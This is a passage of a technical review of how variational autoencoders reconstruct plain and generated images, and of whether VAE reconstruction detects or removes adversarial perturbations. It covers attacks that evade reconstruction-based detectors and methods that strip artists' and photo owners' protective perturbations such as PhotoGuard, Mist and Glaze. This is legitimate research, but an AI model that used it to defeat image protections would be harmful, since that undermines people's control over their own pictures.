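### A likely image isn't always a well-reconstructed one

Many experiments on plain images report likelihood, the probability that the VAE assigns to an image, and not reconstruction error. The two can disagree sharply. The reconstruction part of a Bernoulli decoder's log-likelihood is

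$$\sum_i \big[x_i \log \hat{x}_i + (1-x_i)\log(1-\hat{x}_i)\big],$$

where $x_i$ is a pixel of the input and $\hat{x}_i$ the same pixel of the reconstruction. A plain mid-grey image of 784 pixels scores $784 \log 0.5 \approx -543$ even if the reconstruction is perfect. A black image scores $784 \log 0.9 \approx -83$ if every pixel comes out too bright by 0.1. The black image has the far better score, although its reconstruction error is 2.8 and the grey image's is zero.

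In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021) measured the log-likelihood of uniform images ranging from black to white. It formed a U shape, high for black and white images and low for the greys in between. They used a continuous version of the Bernoulli distribution and calculated that perfect reconstructions would have produced nearly the same curve. The U shape is therefore almost no evidence of how well the VAE reconstructs plain images.

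This bias also explains the clothing VAE's poor Bernoulli score in the table above. Images of digits have more black pixels than images of clothes, so they can get a higher likelihood even when the VAE reconstructs them as clothes.

Chauhan and colleagues correct the bias by subtracting the score that a perfect reconstruction of the same image would get. For a Bernoulli decoder, the reconstruction part then becomes

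$$-\sum_i \Big[x_i \log\frac{x_i}{\hat{x}_i} + (1-x_i)\log\frac{1-x_i}{1-\hat{x}_i}\Big],$$

which is zero for a perfect reconstruction and negative otherwise. In other words, the correction turns that part of the likelihood back into a measure of reconstruction error. With it, the clothing VAE separated clothes from digits perfectly.

Chauhan and colleagues also found a U shape with a categorical decoder, which outputs a separate probability for each of the 256 possible pixel values and so shouldn't have this bias. The decoder concentrated its probability on the correct value for black and white pixels, but spread it over neighbouring values for greys. They also found that the VAE gave the correct pixel values lower probability in high-contrast images than in low-contrast ones. By that measure, plain images should be among the easiest to reconstruct, since they have no contrast.

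They reduce the effect of contrast by stretching each image so that its pixel values fill the whole range from black to white. This can't help with a perfectly plain image, because the formula divides by the range of its pixel values, which is zero. Even with both corrections, VAEs trained on CIFAR-10 remained poor at recognising unfamiliar images.

### Constant images in *Likelihood Regret*

Xiao and colleagues gave two VAEs with categorical decoders images of a single random brightness or colour. They report the result in bits per pixel value, where a lower number means a more probable image:

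| Test images | VAE trained on clothing | VAE trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training images | 3.20 | 4.12 |
| Constant | 4.21 | 2.49 |
| Random noise | 8.89 | 5.98 |

The clothing VAE assigned lower probability to constant images than to clothes, as one would hope, but the CIFAR-10 VAE assigned them far higher probability than the photographs it was trained on. The difference was 1.63 bits per pixel value, or about 5,000 bits per image of 3,072 values.

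These likelihoods imply that the CIFAR-10 VAE's decoder can produce nearly plain images, even though CIFAR-10 presumably contains few or none. The probability of an image is an average over all codes, so at least one code must give the image that probability or more. At 2.49 bits per value, this code gives the correct pixel values a typical probability of at least $2^{-2.49} \approx 18\%$, with 256 values possible.

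The score that gives *Likelihood Regret* its name tests whether the encoder finds the best code. Xiao and colleagues first compute the likelihood bound with the encoder's own output. They then keep the decoder fixed and optimise the distribution over codes for that one image. The regret is the improvement:

$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \max_{q}\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,q) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta,q_\phi).$$

The regret is at most the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, because that divergence equals the gap between the bound and $\log p_\theta(x)$. If the regret is large, then the encoder doesn't match its decoder on that image.

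For the CIFAR-10 VAE, regret separated constant images from photographs with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.258 for likelihood. This is good evidence that, even on images the decoder can produce well, the encoder can be much further from the correct posterior than it is on images like its training data, which the linear formula leaves out. But regret is slow for screening inputs because each image needs its own optimisation. Chauhan and colleagues computed their score 50 to 100 times faster.

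### Plain areas in the VAEs of image generators

Stable Diffusion and many other current image generators are latent diffusion models, in which a diffusion model produces a code and the decoder of a VAE turns it into an image. These VAEs have codes of many thousands of numbers and are trained on a wide variety of pictures, so they should reconstruct plain images closely. The few direct tests suggest that they do, with small but systematic errors.

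The clearest test is in a bug report, *VAE produces grid-like tile artifacts on flat regions*, from developers who were adapting the VAE of the video generator LTX-2.3. They encoded and decoded a clip of one constant green. In the green channel, the average error was 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one step of an 8-bit image file, but the largest error was 0.124, or about 32 steps. The output had strong artefacts at the edges of the frame and a regular grid pattern that matched the four-pixel blocks in which the VAE processes images.

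The developers attribute the grid to the decoder layers that enlarge the image. If they are right, the grid doesn't come from the VAE pulling a plain image towards natural ones. They believe the same pattern is present in ordinary video, where the picture's detail hides it.

Autoencoders also alter sharp black-and-white graphics. *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* (2024) tested the autoencoders of several latent diffusion models on a simple picture of black and white shapes. The reconstructions had many more distinct colours and a much smaller share of pure black and white pixels than the original.

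Reconstruction can also change the colour of whole areas. *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026), a paper on filling in missing parts of images, reports that these VAEs cause noticeable colour shifts that grow with each further reconstruction, so their reconstruction is not a projection. *VIVAT* (2025) describes a VAE whose outputs all had a yellow tint. It links colour shifts and grid patterns to training against a second network that judges the images, and blur to the KL term.

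None of this looks like the clothing VAE's behaviour, where the output shows a different object. *Why Flat Drafts Stay Flat* (2026) helps explain why plain areas stay plain. It finds that replacing regions of photographs with flat colour systematically shifts the average code of those regions. Texture that averages out to zero over the pixels can still shift the code because the encoder is curved. For a small variation $n$ with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, the average of one number in the code is

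$$\mathbb{E}[f_j(x+n)] \approx f_j(x) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H_j\Sigma),$$

where $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f_j$. The linear part cancels, but the second part doesn't. The code therefore records whether an area is flat or textured, and the decoder can reproduce either.

### Generated images reconstruct better than photographs

Comparing how well a latent diffusion model's VAE reconstructs generated images and real photographs also tests how the learned manifold differs from the data manifold. The model's generated images are outputs of the VAE's decoder, so they lie on the learned manifold, but real photographs may not. If the two manifolds were the same, the VAE would reconstruct both kinds of image equally well.

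Variational autoencoder reconstruction does not remove adversarial perturbations. Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024) found in *AEROBLADE* that generated images had consistently lower reconstruction errors than photographs. They used this difference to detect generated images without training a detector, with an average precision of 0.992 (1 is perfect). They measured the error with LPIPS, which compares images through the internal activations of a classifier. Within photographs, errors were largest in complex regions and smaller in areas of a single colour.

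Ricker and colleagues' experiment shows that reconstruction changes photographs more than generated images. They explain that the autoencoder maps a real image to the closest point on its manifold, but the experiment does not show this, and whether it happens depends on the encoder.

*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) shows that the manifold each autoencoder learns is specific to that autoencoder. Pandey encoded and decoded images and measured how far their features moved in a separate vision network. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs, this test caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion when it used the exact decoder that had made them, but only 7% to 42% when it used a nearly identical one. Two releases of the Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder, whose weights differ only slightly, caught 7% and 100% of the same images.

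So decoders trained for the same purpose have measurably different manifolds, and at most one of them could match the data manifold exactly. The differences are usually too small to see, but adversarial perturbations are often that small as well.

Low reconstruction error also doesn't reliably show whether an image is natural or generated, because simple images have low error either way. Pandey blurred photographs until they were as close to the originals as the autoencoder's copies were. By pixel error, the blurred photographs looked more like generated images than the unblurred ones did (AUROC 0.98). In another test, AEROBLADE wrongly flagged 48% of slightly degraded photographs as generated, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary ones.

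### Detecting attacks by reconstruction error

These results are a problem for detectors like MagNet's, which reject any image with a large reconstruction error. Suppose ordinary photographs have an error of about 3 and the detector rejects anything above 4. The linear case then gives:

- An ordinary photograph with a perturbation of length 1 outside the subspace has an error of $\sqrt{3^2+1^2} \approx 3.2$, and passes.
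- The clean plain image from the start of this section has an error of 8.9, and the detector rejects it.
- If the subspace is wide enough to contain plain images, an attacked plain image has an error of only 1. It passes more easily than a clean photograph.

Large perturbations of simple images are easier to detect. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers together with a network (not a VAE) that reconstructs the input from the classifier's last hidden layer. One classifier was an ordinary convolutional network, and the other was a capsule network, which has a separate group of numbers for each class and reconstructs the image from the predicted class's group alone. They used the same detection rule as for VAEs and set the threshold to reject 5% of clean validation images.

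They first attacked only the classifier, using projected gradient descent. They then used an attack that also lowers the reconstruction error, much as Carlini and Wagner had done against MagNet's detectors. The table gives the share of attacked images that both fooled the classifier and escaped detection, under the first attack and then the second:

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Capsule network | Ordinary network |
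|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% → 38% | 0% → 71% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 51% → 76% | 34% → 90% |
| House numbers | 0.1 | 68% → 98% | 92% → 100% |

On MNIST, when attacks were not designed to evade the detector, it caught every successful projected gradient descent attack. But the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the classifier and escaped detection on 19% of digits for the capsule network and 63% for the ordinary network. On images of house numbers, the detector missed most attacks, even those not designed to evade it. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the use of pixel distance, which matches visual similarity less well on colour images. They also note that many of the undetected images for the capsule network looked like the wrong class, so rejecting them would not clearly have been right.

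Detectors of generated images are also vulnerable to small perturbations. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) used them to reduce the accuracy of three detectors, including AEROBLADE, to nearly zero.

Qin and colleagues also tried harmless changes to digits, such as fog, inverted brightness and added lines. For these three changes, their detectors flagged nearly all the images that the classifier got wrong. This is useful for avoiding mistakes, but it confirms that reconstruction error doesn't distinguish an attack from an unusual picture.

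The ordinary network's detector did worse on some other changes. It missed most of the network's mistakes on blurred digits and about half of those on rotated ones, though the network made few mistakes on either. But the network misclassified 73% of low-contrast digits, and the detector missed two thirds of those mistakes (49% of all low-contrast digits). A low-contrast digit is close to a plain image, so the network could presumably reconstruct it with a small error even without recognising it. The capsule network misclassified 92% of the same digits, but its detector caught all of those mistakes.

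Zeng and Liu (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection by restoring lossy inputs with variational autoencoder*, try to separate familiarity from simplicity. They train a VAE to restore degraded images, for example ones that have lost resolution, and score how much closer the output is to the original than the degraded input was:

$$E(x) = e(x, x_{\text{lossy}}) - e(x, x').$$

Here $e$ is the reconstruction error, $x_{\text{lossy}}$ the degraded image and $x'$ the VAE's restoration of it. Restoration should improve a familiar image more, because the decoder has learned the kind of detail that the degraded version lacks. They found that complex images could still score too well, since degrading them does more damage and leaves more room for improvement. They therefore added a correction for complexity. Computing the score requires the original image, but when the input has been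 attacked, the available "original" already contains the perturbation.

### Turning unfamiliar views into familiar ones

VAE reconstruction can also be used deliberately to remove unfamiliar detail. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, used a VAE this way in a small robot car that predicted collisions from a camera image. A new wall colour shouldn't affect the prediction, but a new obstacle should make the car cautious.

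They trained the VAE on views from familiar surroundings, with a code of 32 numbers for images of 64 by 36 pixels. When the car sees something new, the system works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the view into a cloud of codes.
2. The decoder turns several codes from the cloud into familiar-looking views.
3. A collision predictor estimates the time to a crash from each of these views.
4. The car asks a person for help if the average time, minus a multiple of the spread between the estimates, is less than two seconds.

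The spread of guesses is meant to handle images with no good familiar equivalent, such as McAllister and colleagues' example of a foreign traffic sign. A single best guess might replace a stop sign with one that means go, whereas several different guesses would show the uncertainty.

They trained the system in one building and tested it on recordings from another. The table gives the share of crashes averted without and with the VAE, depending on how much of the time the car drove without help:

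| Collision predictor | Autonomous 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 85.3% → 87.5% | 73.9% → 76.1% | 50.7% → 50.8% |
| Several networks trained separately | 89.6% → 91.4% | 81.7% → 83.0% | 65.2% → 64.0% |
| Concrete dropout | 82.0% → 88.9% | 74.9% → 79.1% | 56.8% → 56.6% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 83.2% → 89.1% | 76.5% → 79.5% | 56.3% → 56.1% |

The last two methods represent uncertainty about the predictor's weights by randomly varying them. The VAE helped by 2 to 7 points when the car could request help half the time, but gave no benefit at 90% autonomy.

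Calling for help whenever the VAE assigned an image a low likelihood averted only 23.6% of crashes at 50% autonomy, whereas stopping at random half the time should avert roughly half. One possible reason is that when a car is about to hit a wall, the wall fills most of the image. The image is then nearly plain, and a VAE may give it a high likelihood.

Replacing unfamiliar detail is harmless here only if the detail doesn't matter for the task. In the reconstructions, floors often changed colour while doors and other obstacles remained. In a simulation with traffic cones, which weren't in the training data, the estimates became more uncertain when a cone came into view. But the method assumes that the encoder still extracts the right layout from images unlike those it was trained on, and McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that it might not. They didn't test adversarial perturbations, which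 would test that assumption most severely.

The spread of a VAE's codes isn't guaranteed to grow for unfamiliar images. In a linear VAE, the covariance of the posterior over codes is $v(W^\top W + vI)^{-1}$, which doesn't depend on the image, so a plain wall, a familiar corridor and an unknown obstacle all get the same spread. Any extra uncertainty about the obstacle has to come from the collision predictor, or from what a deep encoder happens to output for images that its training didn't cover.

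## Tests on protective and poisoning perturbations

Most of the VAE experiments so far used small images and attacks on classifiers. Much of the recent evidence comes from a setting where people perturb their own pictures before publishing them, to stop other people's models from using them. The perturbation is then a defense, and those who want to use the pictures in their models want to remove it.

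These perturbations come in two main forms. Unlearnable examples are training images with correct labels and small perturbations. A classifier trained on them learns to recognise the perturbations instead of the content, so it does badly on ordinary images. Protective perturbations interfere with attempts to edit a picture with an image generator, or to fine-tune a generator on a few photographs so that it can depict the person in them.

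### Why protections target the encoder

When someone edits a picture with Stable Diffusion, the diffusion model never receives the picture itself, only the code from the VAE's encoder $E$. Corrupting the code is therefore enough to spoil everything that follows. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model* (2024) credits Salman and colleagues with the first protection of this kind, in 2023. Their method, PhotoGuard, can push the code towards that of an unrelated picture $x_t$:

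$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|E(x+\delta) - E(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

Tabacof and colleagues had used much the same idea to change what a VAE reconstructs, but the owner of a picture wants to spoil the edit.

The alternative is to compute gradients through the diffusion process too, which takes more computation. The encoder also seems to be the weak point. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) found that attacks lose much of their effect without the encoder's gradients. *CAT* (2025) found distorted latent codes under every protection it tested.

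A comparison by Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, supports the same conclusion. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on protected photographs and scored how well it reproduced the person's face. The score was 0.443 without protection and 0.151 with PhotoGuard, which took about 4 seconds per image. AdvDM, which targets the denoising process, took 11 seconds and reduced the score only to 0.345. But their own method, which also uses the denoising error, reduced it most, to 0.061, so attacking the encoder alone isn't the only effective approach.

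Every protection of this kind that works is a counterexample to the claim that VAEs remove adversarial perturbations, because the generator passes the protected picture through its own VAE encoder and enough of the perturbation survives to ruin the result.

Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, show that reconstructing ordinary pictures well does little to constrain how an encoder responds to perturbations. They retrained the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 so that pictures with a protective perturbation of only 2/255 came out as a high-contrast pattern. Unprotected pictures still came out much as before, with a PSNR of 30.9 dB relative to the original autoencoder's output. (PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, so higher means closer.) This is a case of the two-pixel example in a real image generator,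 with $a$ deliberately made large.

The opposite training also worked. Kang and colleagues used LPIPS to measure how much edits of protected pictures differed from edits of clean ones. The difference was 0.225 for the original model and 0.751 for the altered one. Retraining the encoder to map protected pictures to clean ones reduced the difference to 0.118, below the original model's value. A version they had hardened against such retraining stayed at 0.622, but its PSNR on unprotected pictures was only 25.7 dB.

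### Unlearnable examples and the rate-constrained VAE

The most favourable large set of results for VAEs comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*. Their basic model minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \max\big(D_{KL},\, K\big).$$

Lowering the KL term below the target $K$ does not reduce the loss, so $K$ roughly sets how much information the code carries. Yu and colleagues call this amount the rate.

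The VAE is trained only on the unlearnable images. The usual manifold argument therefore doesn't apply, because the decoder could in principle learn to reproduce the perturbations. The method relies on the limit on the latent code to prevent this.

Yu and colleagues explain why it might. Consider a feature whose average differs between two classes, and let $r$ be half that difference divided by the feature's spread within a class. A perturbation that makes a strong shortcut for the classifier has a large $r$. They prove that, after rescaling to unit variance, the feature's KL divergence from a standard Gaussian lies between

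$$\tfrac12\ln(1+r^2) - \ln 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12\ln(1+r^2).$$

For $r = 10$, this is between 1.6 and 2.3. A VAE that must keep its codes close to a Gaussian therefore has to distort strong shortcuts.

This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The theorem concerns the distribution of one feature over all images, whereas a VAE's KL penalty is computed separately for each image. Encoding a pattern shared by a whole class adds little to that penalty, since identifying one of ten classes takes only about 3.3 bits. A simpler explanation is that a small perturbation contributes little to the squared error, so a VAE with limited capacity reduces its loss only slightly by keeping it. The linear VAE likewise drops the directions of lowest variance first.

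The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that estimates the perturbation from the code and the image's class label. The method subtracts these estimates in two stages and then reconstructs the image. Yu and colleagues trained a new classifier on the purified images and tested it on ordinary ones. The table shows the average accuracy over all the kinds of perturbation they tried on each dataset:

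| Dataset | Kinds of perturbation | Trained on clean images | Trained on unlearnable images | Trained on purified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 94.57% | 15.69% | 90.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 77.61% | 9.34% | 66.20% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 4 | 80.52% | 4.67% | 75.00% |

On CIFAR-10, strong JPEG compression reached 82.64% and a diffusion model trained on clean images reached 84.67%. Doubling the size of the perturbations barely lowered D-VAE's average, which was still 87.63% across the five kinds of perturbation tested.

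Reconstruction accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-10. When Yu and colleagues subtracted the estimates but left out the final reconstruction, average accuracy was only 40.12%. But subtraction matters for some perturbations. Without the first stage, average accuracy was 80.52%, and accuracy on images with a single altered pixel fell from 88.95% to 51.71%.

Purified images can be farther from the clean images than the unlearnable ones are. Yu and colleagues report a PSNR of about 28 dB between the unlearnable CIFAR images and the final output, which corresponds to an L2 distance of about 2.2. Two of the eight kinds of perturbation have an L2 norm of about 1, so by the triangle inequality, the purified images in those two cases are typically at least 1.2 from the clean ones. Accuracy still recovered, much as it does with diffusion purifiers.

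### Does the variational part matter?

Yu and colleagues also compared VAEs with plain autoencoders, which few other studies of purification do. They limited the plain autoencoders by narrowing their layers and then compared the two at equal PSNR. They used three kinds of unlearnable examples:

- For error-minimising noise, which makes training images look already learned, the two did about equally well.
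- For a version of this noise designed to withstand adversarial training, the VAE did better.
- For smooth blocks of colour that are the same for every image in a class, the VAE did better.

This is the best evidence so far that the KL term and the random codes do more to remove perturbations than just blur the output. JPEG also did worse than the VAE at equal PSNR. But narrowing the layers changes the network's size as well as the code's capacity, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the variational part. The comparison also covers only one dataset.

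The perturbations in all these tests targeted classifiers, and their designers had no reason to make them survive a VAE. The results are therefore weak evidence of how D-VAE would perform against unlearnable examples that a data owner computed with D-VAE in mind. Yu and colleagues describe the contest between attack and defence as a cat-and-mouse game.

Results on backdoor attacks, a different kind of poisoning, are less encouraging. In these attacks, the attacker tampers with a model during training so that a small patch in a picture triggers an output of the attacker's choice. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) tested whether adjusting the code of such a picture to lower its reconstruction error would undo the trigger, using a backdoored image encoder rather than a VAE. Strong adjustment stopped the attacker's output, but the correct class ranked first at most 0.20% of the time.

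### Protected pictures and a retrained encoder

In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested purifying pictures with a different encoder from the one the protection targets. They computed six kinds of protection for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with perturbations of up to 16/255, and ran 2,100 editing tasks on pictures of celebrities, objects and animals.

One of the two purifiers, VAE-Trans, keeps the generator's decoder and retrains its encoder. The new encoder receives a picture with random noise and is trained to output the code that the original encoder produces for the clean picture. The other purifier, EditorClean, is a larger generator with a different architecture, also trained to remove noise.

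The table gives the PSNR, in dB, between edits of protected pictures and edits of the clean originals. The last two columns are for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Protection | Version 1.5, no purifier | Version 2.0, no purifier | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 15.09 | 16.38 | 18.53 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 13.87 | 17.30 | 19.35 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 15.32 | 17.66 | 19.32 |
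| Mist | 14.57 | 14.18 | 16.84 | 17.87 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 14.20 | 16.88 | 17.52 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 15.66 | 16.99 | 19.14 |
| None (clean pictures) | – | – | 17.55 | 19.58 |

The last row shows that even on clean pictures, VAE-Trans changes the edits so much that the PSNR is only 17.55. Its scores on protected pictures are mostly within about 1 dB of that, so it removes most of the protections' effect, but it also greatly reduces fidelity. JPEG compression scored 22.23 on clean pictures. When Zhao and colleagues halved the size of the perturbations, JPEG had a higher PSNR than VAE-Trans for all six protections.

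Zhao and colleagues present VAE-Trans as a test of mismatch between encoders, reasoning that a protection that fails against it was too closely tied to one encoder. But the new encoder has both new weights and a learned ability to ignore noise. In the two-pixel calculation, noise alone reduced the unwanted sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues don't report results for an encoder retrained for equally long on clean pictures, which would have separated the two effects. Their result therefore supports explicit denoising at least as much as it supports mismatch.

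Zhao and colleagues also tested IMPRESS, an older purifier that adjusts a picture until a VAE reconstructs it consistently. For five of the six protections, edits made after purification had a lower PSNR than edits made without it. They attribute this to excessive noise and errors that build up over repeated encoding and decoding. The result is evidence against the idea that a picture is clean if a VAE reconstructs it consistently.

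### How well protections survive purification

In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied protections against DreamBooth, a method for fine-tuning a generator on a few photographs of one person. They tried to remove the protections with ordinary image filters and two diffusion models, so the experiment doesn't test VAE reconstruction directly. It does show how much these protections depend on nobody processing the photographs before fine-tuning.

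Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on photographs of one person and measured how closely the faces it generated matched the person's real face. The similarity was 0.69 when the model was fine-tuned on unprotected photographs.

| Protection | Not purified | Image filters | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
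| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The measure counts only images in which a detector finds a face. With Anti-DreamBooth, the detector also found no face in 27% of the images before purification, but it found one in every image afterward. The figures cover one person and 30 generated images per prompt, so small differences mean little. Chen and colleagues report the same trend for other people.

HF-ADB puts its perturbation into fine detail to try to make it harder to remove. Chen and colleagues saw that its ripple-like noise often remained visible after purification. But the noise hardly protected the face even before purification, so its visibility afterward doesn't show that it still works.

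Newer protections are designed with purification in mind. *BlurGuard* (2025) scored its protections by their worst result across seven purification methods, and they beat earlier ones in almost every comparison on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Park and colleagues also include simple processing when training their method. These approaches are equivalent to adaptive attacks, with the image owner in the attacker's role, so tests on older protections probably overstate how easily purification will defeat newer ones.

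### Training the encoder against attacks

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, start from the opposite observation, that perturbations easily mislead the standard VAE of Stable Diffusion. Their remedy, the Smooth Robust Latent VAE, is adversarial training for the encoder. Each training step has two parts:

1. Find a perturbation of up to 8/255 that makes the reconstruction as different as possible from the clean picture.
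2. Adjust the encoder so that the perturbed picture reconstructs as the clean one.

Another penalty keeps the codes of clean pictures near their old values, because the decoder and the diffusion model are unchanged and were built to work with those codes.

On pictures with PhotoGuard's perturbation, the standard VAE's reconstructions had a PSNR of 19.67 dB (a typical pixel error of 0.104), and the retrained VAE's had 27.23 dB (0.044). A perturbation within the limit of 16/255 changes no pixel by more than 0.063. If PhotoGuard stayed within that limit here, and Lee and colleagues compared the outputs with the clean pictures, then the standard VAE's reconstructions were farther from the originals than the protected pictures were. Ordinary blur accounts for some of the 0.104, but probably not most of it, since the retrained VAE uses the same decoder and its error is less than half as large.

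Reconstruction of clean pictures didn't get much worse. On ImageNet, the PSNR rose from 23.53 to 24.48 dB, while LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16. A weaker penalty on changed codes made reconstruction more robust, raising the PSNR on PhotoGuard's pictures to 28.38 dB, but Lee and colleagues kept the stronger penalty to preserve quality on clean pictures.

They then edited protected pictures with both VAEs and compared the results with edits of the originals, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is closer):

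| Protection | Standard VAE | Retrained VAE |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221.1 | 68.4 |
| Mist | 146.1 | 60.5 |
| Glaze | 86.4 | 57.3 |

The retrained encoder also helped against Nightshade, which poisons a generator's training data so that, for example, a request for a cake produces a car. A generator trained with the standard VAE produced cars even when few of the pictures were poisoned, while one that used the retrained VAE still produced cakes. The retrained VAE remained effective at perturbations of 15/255, almost twice the size used in its training.

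Lee and colleagues do not describe a test in which the owner computes the protection for the retrained encoder, so the gains could come partly from real robustness and partly from the attacks having targeted a different encoder. Real robustness is plausible because the Smooth Encoder withstood attacks computed on itself, though that test used only coloured digits.

### Does it matter which model the perturbation targets?

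D-VAE uses a VAE to remove perturbations that target another model, while PhotoGuard's perturbations target the VAE itself and succeed against it. Whether a VAE removes a perturbation may therefore depend on which model the perturbation targets.

The best support comes from two tests of Step1X-Edit, an image editor with a newer architecture. Zhao and colleagues first gave it pictures with protections computed for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it edited them about as well as clean ones. Four other systems, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, did the same. When the researchers recomputed three of the protections for Step1X-Edit itself, its edits were badly distorted. So the newer editor isn't immune, and the earlier protections failed because they targeted a different model. However, the first test used only a few example pictures, and it compared whole editing systems, not VAEs alone.

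The summary does not hold within the Stable Diffusion family. In the table of editing results, protections computed for version 1.5 worked about as well on version 2.0, and slightly better by PSNR in four of six cases. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that a protection trained with the VAE of version 1.5 still disrupts style imitation by version 2.1. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) found that protections lost little effectiveness between versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, and found preliminary signs of an effect on Stable Diffusion 3. Protections probably transfer between the earlier versions because their encoders are very similar.

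Separately trained encoders can also share weaknesses, as the surrogate attack on MagNet showed. Whether purification works seems to depend on how closely the purifying encoder resembles the encoders the perturbation targets.

The second half of the summary also has exceptions. *IPV-Bench* (2026) tested protections against models that turn a picture into a video, with perturbations of up to 16/255. No protection had a clear effect on more than two of the models, and protections often failed even on the model they targeted. No computed perturbation carried over to other models better than random noise did. Targeting a model's encoder therefore doesn't guarantee success against the whole model.

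None of these experiments isolates the VAE. VAE-Trans and the Smooth Robust Latent VAE combine a different encoder with training against noise or attacks, while the commercial editors differ from Stable Diffusion in almost every component. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two differently designed VAEs on clean pictures only, compute perturbations for each, and pass both sets through both VAEs. If a mismatch between VAEs is enough, each should remove the other's perturbations without any denoising training. Recomputing the protections to target Lee and colleagues' encoder would show how much of its robustness remains.
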